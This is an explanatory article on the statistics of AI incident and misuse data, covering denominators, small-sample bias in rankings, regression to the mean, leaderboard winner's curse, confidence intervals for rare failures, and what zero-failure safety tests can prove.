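# Small denominators and normalization choices in AI incident and misuse statistics

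## Counts, rates and denominators in AI harm statistics

Statistics on AI harm count the times an AI system hurt, cheated or wronged someone, came close to doing so, or misbehaved in a test. Journalists, regulators, insurers and AI companies use these figures to compare companies, a model with its predecessor, or one year with the last. A count alone is rarely enough for these comparisons, because the number of harms grows with the amount of use as well as with the danger of each use. Road-safety statisticians therefore divide crashes by miles driven. For most AI systems, a count of harms is published without a comparable measure of use to divide it by.

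In an invented example, people report 30 harms from a chatbot called Alder and 10 from one called Birch over the same year. Alder's count is three times as high. But people held 10 million conversations with Alder and 1 million with Birch, so Birch has the higher rate, with 10 reported harms per million conversations compared with 3 for Alder.

The 30 and the 10 are *numerators*, the counts of harmful events. The conversation totals are *denominators*, the numbers of opportunities or trials. Dividing a numerator by its denominator gives a *rate*. *Exposure* is the amount of use during which a harm could occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines it as "the opportunity for harm to occur". *Normalization* is the choice of what to divide by and which cases to compare.

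The choice of denominator can change the ranking. Suppose Alder's conversations came from 1 million users and Birch's from 500,000. The rates per million users are then 30 for Alder and 20 for Birch, so Alder is again the worse of the two. Both calculations are correct, but as Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) write in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, "The denominator defines the question." The rate per conversation suits someone about to type a question, and the rate per user suits a parent deciding whether a child should have an account.

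The numerator also depends on the choice of *unit of analysis*, which is what counts as one case, such as an event, a victim, a news report or an account. If eight of Birch's ten reports are newspaper articles about the same event, Birch has three events, and its rate drops to 3 per million conversations, the same as Alder's.

Birch's observed rate of 10 per million is an estimate of the true probability that a conversation with Birch leads to harm, which nobody observes. Statisticians call the true quantity the *estimand*. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, base a critique of AI safety testing on this distinction. A claim that one system is safer than another is about two estimands. The observed figures are only evidence about them, so an analyst can get the arithmetic right and still compare the wrong things.

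### Rival denominators in a hospital

Santoro (2026) named the problem of the missing divisor in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*. Santoro asks what it would mean if reported AI harms doubled in a year. Systems might be failing more often, people might be detecting more of the failures or reporting more of them, or deployment might have doubled. The count alone can't distinguish between these explanations. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that incident databases cannot measure risk without data on how widely people use the systems and how often they report failures.

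Knowing that a technology is widely used does little to help calculate a rate of harm. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but the relevant denominator is the number of hiring decisions that AI shaped, which nobody collects.

Healthcare is Santoro's hardest case because it has several possible denominators, and they give different rates. The finest is the model output, which covers every risk score, prediction or warning flag that a system generates, whether or not a clinician sees it. A single hospital stay can produce hundreds of these. The AI-assisted decision, in which a system recommends something and a clinician responds, is coarser. The coarsest is the patient encounter during which any AI system was running, however minor its role.

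The choice of denominator can greatly change a harm rate. Suppose a hospital records 1,000 encounters with AI running, 5,000 assisted decisions within them, and 200,000 model outputs, and four patients are harmed. The hospital can report 4 harms per 1,000 encounters, 0.8 per 1,000 decisions, or 0.02 per 1,000 outputs. Santoro adds that each denominator implies a different theory of where responsibility lies.

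The three denominators also differ in how easily someone can manipulate them. A vendor can halve its rate per output by recalculating every patient's risk score twice as often, without making any patient safer. Recalculating scores doesn't change the rate per encounter, but that rate treats encounters involving a background scheduling tool the same as those in which a system picked the treatment. The assisted decision looks like the best of the three if hospitals could count it, but most electronic health records do not flag such decisions today. Even an accurate rate per assisted decision would not show whether the AI caused the harm, which Santoro says requires a comparison with unassisted care.

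Industry-wide trends also depend on the choice of measure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of AI insurance, combines active users, tokens (the fragments of text that models process) and spending on access to models into one index of use. This index is rising substantially faster than incidents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which monitors AI incidents in the news, instead divides incidents by all AI-related news events. In its *AI incidents analysis and trends*, the number of reported incidents rises while their share of AI-related news events stays stable. This share describes the make-up of AI news, so it would fall in a year of many product launches even if every system remained as harmful as before.

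### Four kinds of statistic

*Incident databases* are public catalogues of AI harms, drawn mostly from news reports. Contributors submit articles to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and human editors decide which ones describe a specific event of alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part. Under AIID's rules, all articles about one event belong to one incident (Atherton and McGregor, 2026, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*). The OECD's monitor instead uses language models to read and sort clusters of news stories. Articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to be recorded as a separate event (OECD, *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*).

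Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents in the AIID and 9,218 in the OECD monitor. The OECD monitor also listed 5,312 "hazards", events that could plausibly have led to harm. The two probably draw on largely overlapping sources. Much of the sixfold gap in incidents must therefore come from how each one gathers stories and splits them into incidents.

Counting incidents is also different from counting harms. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found two entries covering two instances for 2024, and twelve entries covering between 10,014 and 110,025 instances for 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries that described broad patterns of chatbot behaviour. The database's editors had anticipated this problem. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam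 (2022) asked whether each person misidentified by a hypothetical facial recognition system at a checkpoint should count as a new incident. They proposed filing such repeats as "variants" of the first. This spares the editors an impossible workload, but it means that one incident may represent any number of people. Neither database comes with a denominator, and Atherton and McGregor warn researchers against presenting AIID counts as comparative safety rates without one.

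*Red-team success rates* come from deliberate attacks. A red team sends a model harmful requests, often in disguise, and a judge (a person, a rule or another model) decides whether each response counts as a success for the attacker. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that succeed. The testers count the cases, and a case is either a request or a single attempt, depending on the study. There is always a denominator because the testers choose the number of trials, but that number is a poor measure of exposure, since a few hundred prompts from a research group are not a sample of what the public types. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, stresses that the resulting harm rate also depends on the attack method, the assumed attacker, the scoring rule and the sampling, so it can change even when the model does not.

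AI companies also publish *threat reports*, accounts of people who used their products for fraud, hacking or covert propaganda. The company itself finds the accounts, judges who is behind them and picks the cases to publish. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two "clusters" of ChatGPT accounts that likely originated in China. A cluster is a set of accounts that investigators attribute to one operation, and deciding which accounts belong takes judgment. OpenAI also found a group of accounts on X that spread false claims about stolen ChatGPT data. None of them appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, but OpenAI judged them likely part of the second operation, so the count stayed at two. A more cautious investigator might have counted three. The report doesn't give the number of banned accounts, cases investigated or users,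 so readers can't calculate a rate from it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that one threat actor may use different AI models at different stages of the work. A single company then sees only part of the operation, and two companies may each count it.

*Company reports to authorities* are reports that a law or an official order requires companies to file. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires makers and operators of automated vehicles to report certain crashes. Each report counts as one case, but Lin and colleagues point out that several reports may concern the same crash, that companies differ in how much they learn about their crashes, and that the data are not adjusted for exposure. Santoro treats automated vehicles as the one AI field largely free of the denominator problem, but that holds only once someone has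 combined the crash reports with mileage from another source.

For other AI systems, outsiders often lack even the numerator, the number of incidents. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require some companies to report serious incidents, but Mengesha and colleagues note that neither law requires the reports to be published. Companies have little reason to volunteer more. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, attributes this to liability, because a plaintiff's lawyer could use a careful written record of harm against the company.

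### Three ways to get a false difference

Alder had 3 reported harms per million conversations and Birch had 10, but this difference could be false for three separate reasons.

One problem is that Birch has too few cases. If its true rate is exactly 10 per million and harms occur independently, another million conversations would usually produce 4 to 17 harms, and about one time in forty the number would fall outside that range. This variation is random error, which a confidence interval expresses as a range around the estimated rate. The interval narrows as cases accumulate. A hundred times as many conversations would produce about 1,000 harms, and the estimated rate would usually fall between roughly 9.4 and 10.6 per million.

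Another problem is using the wrong divisor, so that the rates compare unlike things. If people turn to Birch in a personal crisis and to Alder for help with spreadsheets, a conversation with one presents a different sort of opportunity for harm than a conversation with the other. A fair comparison would set crisis conversations against crisis conversations. Chouldechova and colleagues give the medical parallel of a trial that compares survival two years after a new treatment with survival three years after the old one. Enrolling more patients would make both percentages more precise and the gap between them more statistically significant, but the comparison would still be unfair.

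The remaining fault is selective counting, since the figures cover only reported harms. Suppose journalists watch Birch closely, so that half of its harms are reported, compared with one in ten of Alder's. The true totals are then 300 for Alder and 20 for Birch, or 30 and 20 per million conversations, which makes Alder the more dangerous product. If both products had a hundred times the use, there would be 3,000 and 1,000 reports, but the observed rates would still be 3 and 10 per million, and readers would be far more confident in the wrong ranking.

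Selection effects like these are normal in AI harm data. Atherton and McGregor expect the AIID to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and reporting in English. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks through software tools), is also skewed, but for different reasons. Its largest block of sources comes from one independent research site, and vendors with mature disclosure programmes are more visible in it, so ranking companies by such counts would penalise those that publish most.

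Collecting more of the same data fixes only the first fault. Kaur lists three things that a safety test needs: enough trials, inputs that resemble real use, and some assurance that a pass reflects safety rather than familiarity with the test. Adding similar prompts meets only the first need. Different kinds of data can do more. Breaking down Birch's conversations by purpose would help correct the denominator, and auditing how many harms go unreported would help account for selection. More generally, according to Lin and colleagues, additional data improve an evaluation only when they reduce uncertainty about how the observation relates to the claim.

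Mengesha and colleagues argue that a stable bias from selective counting cancels out when an analyst compares two periods instead of two systems. If one in ten of Alder's harms is reported every year, a doubling of reports means a doubling of harms, even though the count is only a tenth of the true number. The argument is sound, but AI data are seldom that stable. *The Agent Incident Registry* lists media attention, regulation, product adoption and researchers' tools as factors that change over time. The counting method can change too. In November 2024 the OECD changed how its monitor classifies news, and it has had to reclassify the older entries to keep the series consistent.

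## Why the smallest samples take the top and bottom of a ranking

Random error is the only source of false differences whose size an analyst can calculate before collecting data. It depends on the true rate and the number of trials. Measured rates tend to be furthest from the true rates, in both directions, for systems with few trials, so these systems tend to rank first and last.

### The standard error of a proportion

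Suppose a system fails a safety prompt with true probability p and is tested on n prompts. Each prompt scores 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, so the long-run average score is p. The *variance* is the average squared distance from p. A failure has probability p and scores 1 − p above the average, while a pass has probability 1 − p and scores p below it. The variance is therefore p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p).

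If the outcomes are independent, their variances add, so the number of failures has variance np(1 − p). The observed failure rate is the number of failures divided by n. Dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n², so the rate has variance p(1 − p)/n. The square root of this, √(p(1 − p)/n), is the *standard error* of the proportion, roughly the typical distance between the observed rate and the true one.

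The error in the failure rate falls only with the square root of n, the number of prompts, because lucky and unlucky results only partly cancel. With four times as many prompts, the number of failures is typically twice as far from its expected value. Dividing that gap by four times as many prompts gives half the error in the rate. Cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many prompts.

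Wainer (2007), in *The Most Dangerous Equation*, names the general form of this rule after Abraham de Moivre, who described it in 1730, and blames ignorance of it for centuries of expensive mistakes. The oldest was at the English mint, where from 1150 inspectors weighed coins in batches of perhaps 100 and set the tolerance as though a batch's total error grew in proportion to the number of coins. The error actually grows with the square root of that number, so the tolerance for 100 coins was ten times too wide. Someone at the mint could pick out the heavy coins, recast them lighter and keep the spare gold, and the batch would still pass.

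### Ten equally safe systems

Suppose ten AI systems all have a true failure rate of 10%. Testers try five of them on 20 prompts each and the other five on 1,000 each. The standard error of the measured failure rate is 6.7 percentage points for each system in the first group and 0.95 for each in the second.

A system tested on 20 prompts has a 12% chance of showing no failures (0.9²⁰), and the chance that at least one of the five does so is about 48%. Each system also has a 13% chance of failing four or more prompts, a rate of 20% or higher, and the chance that at least one of the five does so is about 51%. With 1,000 prompts, neither result is realistically possible, because a rate of 20% would be more than ten standard errors above the true rate.

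In a ranking of all ten systems, those with small samples take both first and last place about 78% of the time. If every system were tested on the same number of prompts, any given five would take both places only 22% of the time. The ranking might well show a "safest" system with no failures and a "most dangerous" one that fails a fifth of its prompts. The thoroughly tested systems would sit between them, mostly with failure rates of 8% to 12%, and only their figures would be reliable.

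### Rural counties and small schools

American kidney-cancer statistics show the same pattern, with small counties in both the lowest and highest tenths. Wainer describes both groups as mostly rural and in the Midwest, South and West, and many counties in the highest tenth border ones in the lowest. Among small counties the rate runs from 0 to 20 per 100,000, while the big ones are all near 5. Someone who saw only one group could find a plausible cause in rural life, such as clean air and fresh food for the low rates or poverty and poor access to doctors for the high ones.

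In *Reproducing the kidney cancer example from BDA*, Ryder reworks data from the 1980s and shows that a single death could move a county of 1,000 people from the lowest tenth of the ranking to the highest. The typical death rate over the decade was about 1 in 10,000, so one death gave such a county ten times the average rate. It could not rank in the middle, because no whole number of deaths would give it an average rate. A test with 20 prompts has a milder form of this problem, since its failure rate can only change in steps of five percentage points.

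Misreading the same pattern cost more in education. In the late 1990s the Gates Foundation began paying for small high schools across the United States, and by 2001 its education grants had reached about $1.7 billion. Advocates pointed out that small schools were unusually common among the best performers. Wainer and Harris Zwerling checked this against fifth-grade reading scores from 1,662 Pennsylvania schools. Six of the top 50 schools were among the smallest 3%, four times the expected share, but so were nine of the bottom 50. Across all the schools, size made almost no difference to the average fifth-grade score.

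*The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures* (Kane and Staiger, 2002) found that small schools were much more likely than large ones to win a North Carolina award given each year to the 25 schools whose pupils had gained most. Over four years, 27.7% of the smallest tenth of elementary schools won at least once, compared with 1.2% of the largest tenth. The average gain in maths didn't differ significantly with size, but its variance among the smallest schools was more than four times that among the largest. The state also sent assistance teams to its worst-performing schools, and all but one of the elementary schools that received a team were among the smallest 40%.

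Wainer concludes that the foundation spent more than a billion dollars on a statistical mistake. That is probably too harsh, since the grants also paid for changes in teaching and curriculum. But Gates (2009) conceded in the *2009 Annual Letter* that many of the small schools had not improved achievement "in any significant way". The few great successes were mostly charter schools with much longer school days.

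### What happens when the worst system is retested

Suppose that one of the 20-prompt systems fails four prompts and comes last. Its developer retrains it and tests it on 20 new prompts. If the retraining did nothing, the true failure rate is still 10%, and the system has an 87% chance of failing fewer than four prompts. On average, the observed rate will fall from 20% to 10%, which will make the retraining look successful. The system that failed no prompts on its first test has an 88% chance of failing at least one on a second, and its developer may look for an update that made it worse even though the system hasn't changed.

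When someone picks a group for its extreme result on one measurement and then measures it again, the second result tends to be closer to the average. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. Bland and Altman (1994), in *Regression towards the mean*, trace the name to Francis Galton's study of the heights of parents and their children. Morton and Torgerson (2005), in *Regression to the mean*, warn that people readily mistake this drift toward the average for the effect of a treatment. Wainer notes that small hospitals win praise for exceptional results and then slip, and commentators explain that fame has overloaded the hospitals.

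When Massachusetts released its test scores in November 1999, Provincetown, where only 22 pupils had taken the test, showed the greatest improvement. The *Boston Globe* reported at length on how the town had changed its teaching.

Kane and Staiger offer a way to measure how much of the change in a school's scores is temporary. If yearly scores were pure noise, a lucky year would produce a rise and then a fall, and the correlation between one year's change and the next would be −0.5. If every change were permanent and unrelated to the one before, the correlation would be zero. For fourth-grade maths in North Carolina it was −0.37, which implies that 74% of the variance in yearly changes was temporary. This variance came partly from the small number of pupils and partly from one-off events, such as a dog barking in the parking lot on test day. Anyone with three or more rounds of results for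 a set of AI systems could run the same calculation.

Official statistics can have this fault for years. Scotland's annual bulletin on speed cameras generally compared crashes in the three years before installation with those in the most recent three years. Transport Scotland later acknowledged that the comparison did not account for regression to the mean or the general trend, and so gave no reliable estimate of the cameras' effect. Authorities tend to put cameras where crashes have recently been frequent, and crashes at many of these sites would have fallen without one.

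Language models add another source of chance, because the same model can answer the same prompt differently. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested one small open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on 876 harmful prompts under 20 settings of the random seed and temperature, which controls how random the output is. The safety verdict changed at least once for 32% of the prompts (27% with a different judge model). A developer who reruns only the prompts that failed last time will therefore see some of them pass with no change to the model, and will miss the prompts that passed last time but would now fail. Capability scores also vary between runs. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), GPT-4o-mini solved 4 of 30 competition maths problems on its first run and 3 on its second, with identical instructions.

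Regression to the mean can also occur alongside real change. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compared successive versions of two model families, Llama and Qwen, question by question. Questions that the older version usually got wrong mostly improved, and questions that it usually got right mostly worsened, as regression would predict. But Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and better at law, while Qwen 3 did the reverse. The paper treats those shifts as real because regression would not be expected to favour different subjects in the two families.

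A developer can avoid most of this problem by retesting the worst system on new prompts before changing anything, and using only the second result as the baseline. Luck has distorted the first result, because the developer used that result to choose the system.

### Why the winner's score is too good

Equal sample sizes would stop small samples from dominating the top and bottom of a ranking, but the first-place system's score would still be too good, because that system ranks first partly on merit and partly by luck. In the example, where every system has a true failure rate of 10%, the lowest observed rate averages about 3% among the five systems tested on 20 prompts and 8.9% among the five tested on 1,000.

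In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured this "winner's curse" on public leaderboards for language models. They split each benchmark's tasks at random, ranked the models on one half and rescored them on the other. Across 14 benchmarks, the winner scored an average of 2.38 percentage points lower on the second half. Using half the tasks exaggerates the inflation by a factor of about 1.4 (the square root of two), so they also estimated it for the full benchmarks. It was largest on two benchmarks with 50 tasks each, at 3.86 and 3.07 points. Halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks.

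On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the estimated inflation was 0.9 points. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than this estimate. The estimate covers only luck in the choice of tasks. Repeated submissions, or a model's exposure to the answers in training, can inflate a score further.

### When small systems really do differ

Small systems may also really differ from large ones. A chatbot with few users may come from a company with hardly any safety staff or serve an unusually risky purpose. An analyst who attributes every extreme result to chance would miss these differences.

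Wainer found that in eleventh grade, pupils at larger Pennsylvania schools scored higher on average, perhaps because a large high school can afford specialist teachers. Evidence from New York City favours small schools. The city opened more than 200 small high schools from 2002, and at some of them lotteries in effect decided which applicants got in. *Can Small High Schools of Choice Improve Educational Prospects for Disadvantaged Students?* (Bloom and Unterman, 2014) used lotteries with 12,130 participants and found that the small schools raised graduation rates by 9.5 percentage points. This is far better evidence than a list of top performers, because the sample is large and a lottery makes the pupils who win and lose it alike on average. But it doesn't isolate the effect of size. *New York City's Small Schools of Choice* (2018), a review of the research, notes that these schools also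 had new principals and teachers, start-up money and outside partners, and that the city was making other reforms at the time. Principals and teachers interviewed for MDRC's *Sustained Progress* credited academic rigour and close relationships with pupils, which they thought small schools made possible.

Even without a lottery, an analyst can plot the rates against sample size. If small systems are more dangerous as a class, their average rate will be higher than that of large systems. Chance alone would widen the spread of their rates without changing the average, as in the fifth-grade scores.

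The remaining possibility is that the true rates of small systems differ. *All Maps of Parameter Estimates Are Misleading* (Gelman and Price, 1999) explains that the variance of the observed rates equals the variance of the true rates plus the sampling variance, which for a proportion is about p(1 − p)/n. An analyst can therefore test for real differences by calculating the sampling variance and checking whether the observed variance exceeds it.

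The test pools all the systems to get one overall rate, then uses that rate to calculate each system's standard error. It divides each system's distance from the overall rate by that system's standard error, squares the results, and adds them up. If all ten systems share one true rate, the total will average 9, one less than the number of systems, and will exceed 16.9 about one time in twenty.

Suppose five systems tested on 20 prompts each fail 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 of them, and five tested on 1,000 prompts each fail 90, 96, 100, 103 and 111. The overall failure rate is 10%. The chi-squared statistic for the ten systems is 8.3, close to the 9 expected by chance, so failure rates ranging from 0% to 20% are not evidence that the systems differ. If the first five systems had the same percentages on 1,000 prompts each, the statistic would be about 280, which chance could not explain.

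The 16.9 threshold is approximate when the expected number of failures is as low as two. A safer method is to simulate the ten tests, each with its real number of prompts, several thousand times at the overall failure rate and count how often the total is at least as large as the observed one.

A low total doesn't prove that the systems are equally safe. If the true rates of the five small-sample systems had a standard deviation of 5 points, their total would average only about 6, below the threshold of 9.5. Differences that large would matter a great deal to users, but twenty prompts per system are too few to detect them reliably.

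A raw ranking can be untrustworthy even when the total is high. Gelman and Price studied home radon levels in 274 counties and estimated substantial real differences between them. Under their model, a county with one measured home has about a 20% chance of ranking in the top tenth, compared with 7% for a county with 261 homes. Shrinkage estimators correct for this but introduce the opposite bias.

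The test also works on incident counts, with exposure in place of prompts. For Alder's 30 reported harms in 10 million conversations and Birch's 10 in 1 million, the expected numbers at their combined rate are 36.4 and 3.6. Squaring each count's difference from its expected number, dividing by the expected number and adding the results gives 12.2, well past the threshold of 3.8 for two systems. Chance is a poor explanation for the difference in rates if the reports are independent. If Birch's ten reports cover only three events, its count matches the number expected at the new combined rate, and the total falls to zero.

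## Confidence intervals for rates, zero results and ranks

The chi-squared test evaluates a set of systems as a whole. An analyst needs a confidence interval to see how far one system's measured rate could be from its true rate. The interval most textbooks teach is unreliable for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%, and both are common in safety tests.

The textbook 95% interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results fall around the true value in a bell curve, with 95% of the curve within 1.96 standard errors of the centre. The standard error for n results is √(p(1 − p)/n), but the true rate p is unknown, so the formula uses the observed rate instead. If a system fails none of its prompts, the standard error comes out as zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if the test had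 proved that the system never fails. If it fails 1 of 20 prompts, the interval runs from −4.6% to 14.6%, even though a failure rate can't be negative.

Suppose a system with a true failure rate of 10% is tested on 20 prompts. The nominal 95% interval misses the true rate when there are no failures, which happens 12% of the time, and when there are seven or more, which is rare. It therefore contains the true rate only 87.6% of the time.

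### The Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals

The Wilson interval, from 1927, avoids substituting the observed rate for the true one. It consists of every true rate p that would put the observed rate p̂ within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error that belongs to p itself:

|p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n), with z = 1.96

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic in p, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

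(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With z² = 3.84, the interval for 4 failures in 10 prompts has a centre of (0.4 + 0.192)/1.384 = 0.428 and a half-width of 1.96 × √(0.024 + 0.0096)/1.384 = 0.260, so it runs from 16.8% to 68.7%. For zero failures, the lower end is 0 and the upper end simplifies to z²/(n + z²), which for 50 prompts is 3.84/53.84, or 7.1%.

The Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, uses exact binomial probabilities. Its upper end is the true rate at which a result as low as the observed one, or lower, would occur 2.5% of the time, and its lower end is the rate at which a result as high or higher would occur equally often. For 0 failures in 50 prompts, the upper end solves (1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.025, which again gives 7.1%. By symmetry, the interval for 50 failures in 50 prompts is 92.9% to 100%.

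| Failures | Textbook | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 7.1% | 0% to 7.1% |
| 4 of 10 | 9.6% to 70.4% | 16.8% to 68.7% | 12.2% to 73.8% |
| 50 of 50 | 100% to 100% | 92.9% to 100% | 92.9% to 100% |

The Clopper-Pearson interval is guaranteed to contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, but this makes the interval wider. With 20 prompts and a true rate of 10%, it contains the true rate 98.9% of the time, compared with 95.7% for Wilson's. Wilson's coverage can fall slightly below 95% at some rates, but most analysts accept that in exchange for a narrower interval. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) also describes a shortcut from Agresti and Coull, which adds two successes and two failures before applying the textbook formula. Four out of 10 becomes 6 out of 14, and the interval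 runs from 16.9% to 68.8%, almost the same as Wilson's.

### The dispute over small benchmarks

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the textbook standard error for language-model tests. It is simple and extends easily to related questions and to comparisons between models. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, reply that many important current tests have tens or hundreds of questions, and that even large benchmarks are often divided into small categories.

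Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions with known true rates. At 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and less often on smaller tests. The *bootstrap*, which redraws the observed results at random many times and measures how much the average varies, also did badly. If a model passes every question, every redrawn sample is all passes, so the bootstrap interval has zero width, as the textbook interval does. They recommend Wilson intervals or Bayesian ones, which start from a stated prior distribution of plausible rates.

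*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents further simulations for tests with fewer than 100 items. It also recommends Wilson intervals for pass/fail results and warns against the bootstrap. The accompanying software reports no statistics below 15 items.

The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest. With 100 failures in 1,000 prompts, the textbook interval is 8.1% to 11.9% and Wilson's is 8.3% to 12.0%. Bowyer and colleagues accept the textbook method for thousands of questions but decline to name a sample size at which it becomes safe. For safety tests, the number of failures is a better guide than the number of prompts. With 1 failure in 1,000 prompts, the textbook interval still runs from below zero to 0.3%, while Wilson's upper end is nearly twice as high, at 0.56%. Since Wilson's method takes no extra work, there is little reason to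 use the textbook formula for a single pass/fail rate.

### Intervals for event counts

Incident counts need a different formula because the number of opportunities is huge and often only roughly known. If harms are rare and independent, their number follows a *Poisson distribution*, which depends only on the expected count. The exact 95% Poisson interval works like Clopper-Pearson. Its upper end is the expected count at which a total at or below the observed one would occur 2.5% of the time, and its lower end is the expected count at which a total at or above it would occur 2.5% of the time. In a spreadsheet, the lower end for k events is half the 2.5th percentile of a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom, and the upper end is half the 97.5th percentile with 2k + 2 degrees of freedom. Dividing both ends by the exposure turns them into rates.

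Birch's 10 reported harms give an interval of 4.8 to 18.4 per million conversations. Alder's 30 harms in 10 million conversations give an interval of 2.0 to 4.3 per million. If Birch's 10 reports describe only three events, its interval becomes 0.6 to 8.8 per million, which contains Alder's entire interval. These intervals account for random error but not selective reporting.

### What zero failures can prove

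If a test of n prompts finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be above zero. A system with failure rate p passes all n prompts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996. This is the *rule of three*: after zero events in n trials, the upper 95% bound on the rate is about 3/n. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues repeated it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) for surgeons who were reporting no deaths in their series of keyhole operations, and recommended it for n above 30.

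The rule of three gives a one-sided bound, which puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side. Two-sided 95% intervals allow only 2.5% on each side, so their upper ends are higher, at about 3.7/n. After 0 failures in 50 prompts, the rule of three gives 6% and the two-sided intervals give 7.1%. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a test of chatbot advice, reports an upper bound of 5.6% for a model with no failures in 65 responses. This is the upper end of a two-sided Wilson interval, and the rule of three would give 4.6%. A reader comparing two results with no failures should check that both use the same kind of bound.

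An upper bound is also a poor estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious bounds can backfire when used in later calculations. Suppose a developer tests 50 categories of harm on 300 prompts each and finds no failures. The bound for each category is 1%. Adding these bounds gives up to 0.5 expected failures from one prompt in each category. Applying the rule of three to all 15,000 prompts together lowers that limit to 0.01.

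*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes a similar problem in drug safety. When a side effect appears only in reports after a drug goes on sale, the regulatory guidance is for companies to apply the rule of three to the patients in their trials, rather than use a frequency based on voluntary reports, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported. The rule-of-three estimate can overstate how common the side effect is.

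### How much a clean test should change a belief

Kaur measures the weight of a clean test with a *likelihood ratio*, the probability of a clean result if the model is dangerous divided by the probability of a clean result if the model is acceptable. Multiplying the prior odds that the model is dangerous by this ratio gives the odds after the test. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way.

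In Kaur's main example, the dangerous model fails at rate p and the acceptable one at half that rate. After n prompts with no failures, the likelihood ratio of dangerous to acceptable is ((1 − p)/(1 − p/2))ⁿ. With a dangerous rate of 1% and 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, the ratio is about 0.07. Someone who began at even odds would then put the chance that the model is dangerous at about 7%. If the dangerous rate is 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77 and the chance falls only from 50% to about 43%.

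Kaur also calculates how often a dangerous model would pass with no failures. A model that fails 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of passing 299 prompts, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05, which is the rule of three in reverse. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a model has a 59% chance of passing all 520 AdvBench prompts, and reducing that chance to 5% takes 2,995 prompts.

One failure in 520 prompts can be stronger or weaker evidence than none. Suppose a dangerous model fails at rate p and a safer one fails at half that rate. In a test of n prompts, zero failures multiply the odds that the model is dangerous by about e^(−np/2), and one failure multiplies them by about 2e^(−np/2). The two results shift the odds equally, in opposite directions, when np equals the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. For 520 prompts, this means p is 0.13%. One failure is stronger evidence than none when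 p is below this rate, and weaker when p is above it. When p is above 0.27%, even one failure lowers the odds that the model is dangerous. For example, a model that fails 1% of the time would be expected to fail about five of the 520 prompts, so one failure fits the safer hypothesis better.

The crossing point depends on the choice of hypotheses. If the acceptable model never failed, a single genuine failure would rule it out. Kaur makes the related point that testers can show a model is able to produce a harmful output by reproducing it, but can't show that it is unable to, however many prompts produce no harmful output.

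Kaur uses the term *evidential ceiling* for the largest shift in the odds that one result can produce within a given budget. With a limit of 100,000 independent prompts, a clean test cannot even halve the odds of danger if the dangerous rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. A fixed set of prompts is the wrong tool for rates that low. If an adaptive attack campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failed campaign divides the odds of danger by nine. The same shift would take about 4,400 passive prompts at a dangerous rate of 0.1%. These success rates are illustrative. Testers would have to measure them, and a campaign that breaks both kinds of model equally often provides no evidence. A campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the attacker sends, because each prompt depends on the replies to earlier ones.

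### Repeated prompts and effective sample size

All these calculations assume independent trials. Testers often break this assumption by sampling the same prompt many times or writing dozens of prompts from one template. A model that fails a prompt once is more likely to fail it again.

Suppose a tester takes m samples of each prompt, and any two results for the same prompt have correlation r. The variance of the sum of those m results is made up of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, and each covariance is r times as large as a variance. The variance of the sum is therefore 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be if the results were independent. Survey statisticians call this factor the *design effect*. Dividing the number of results by it gives the *effective sample size*.

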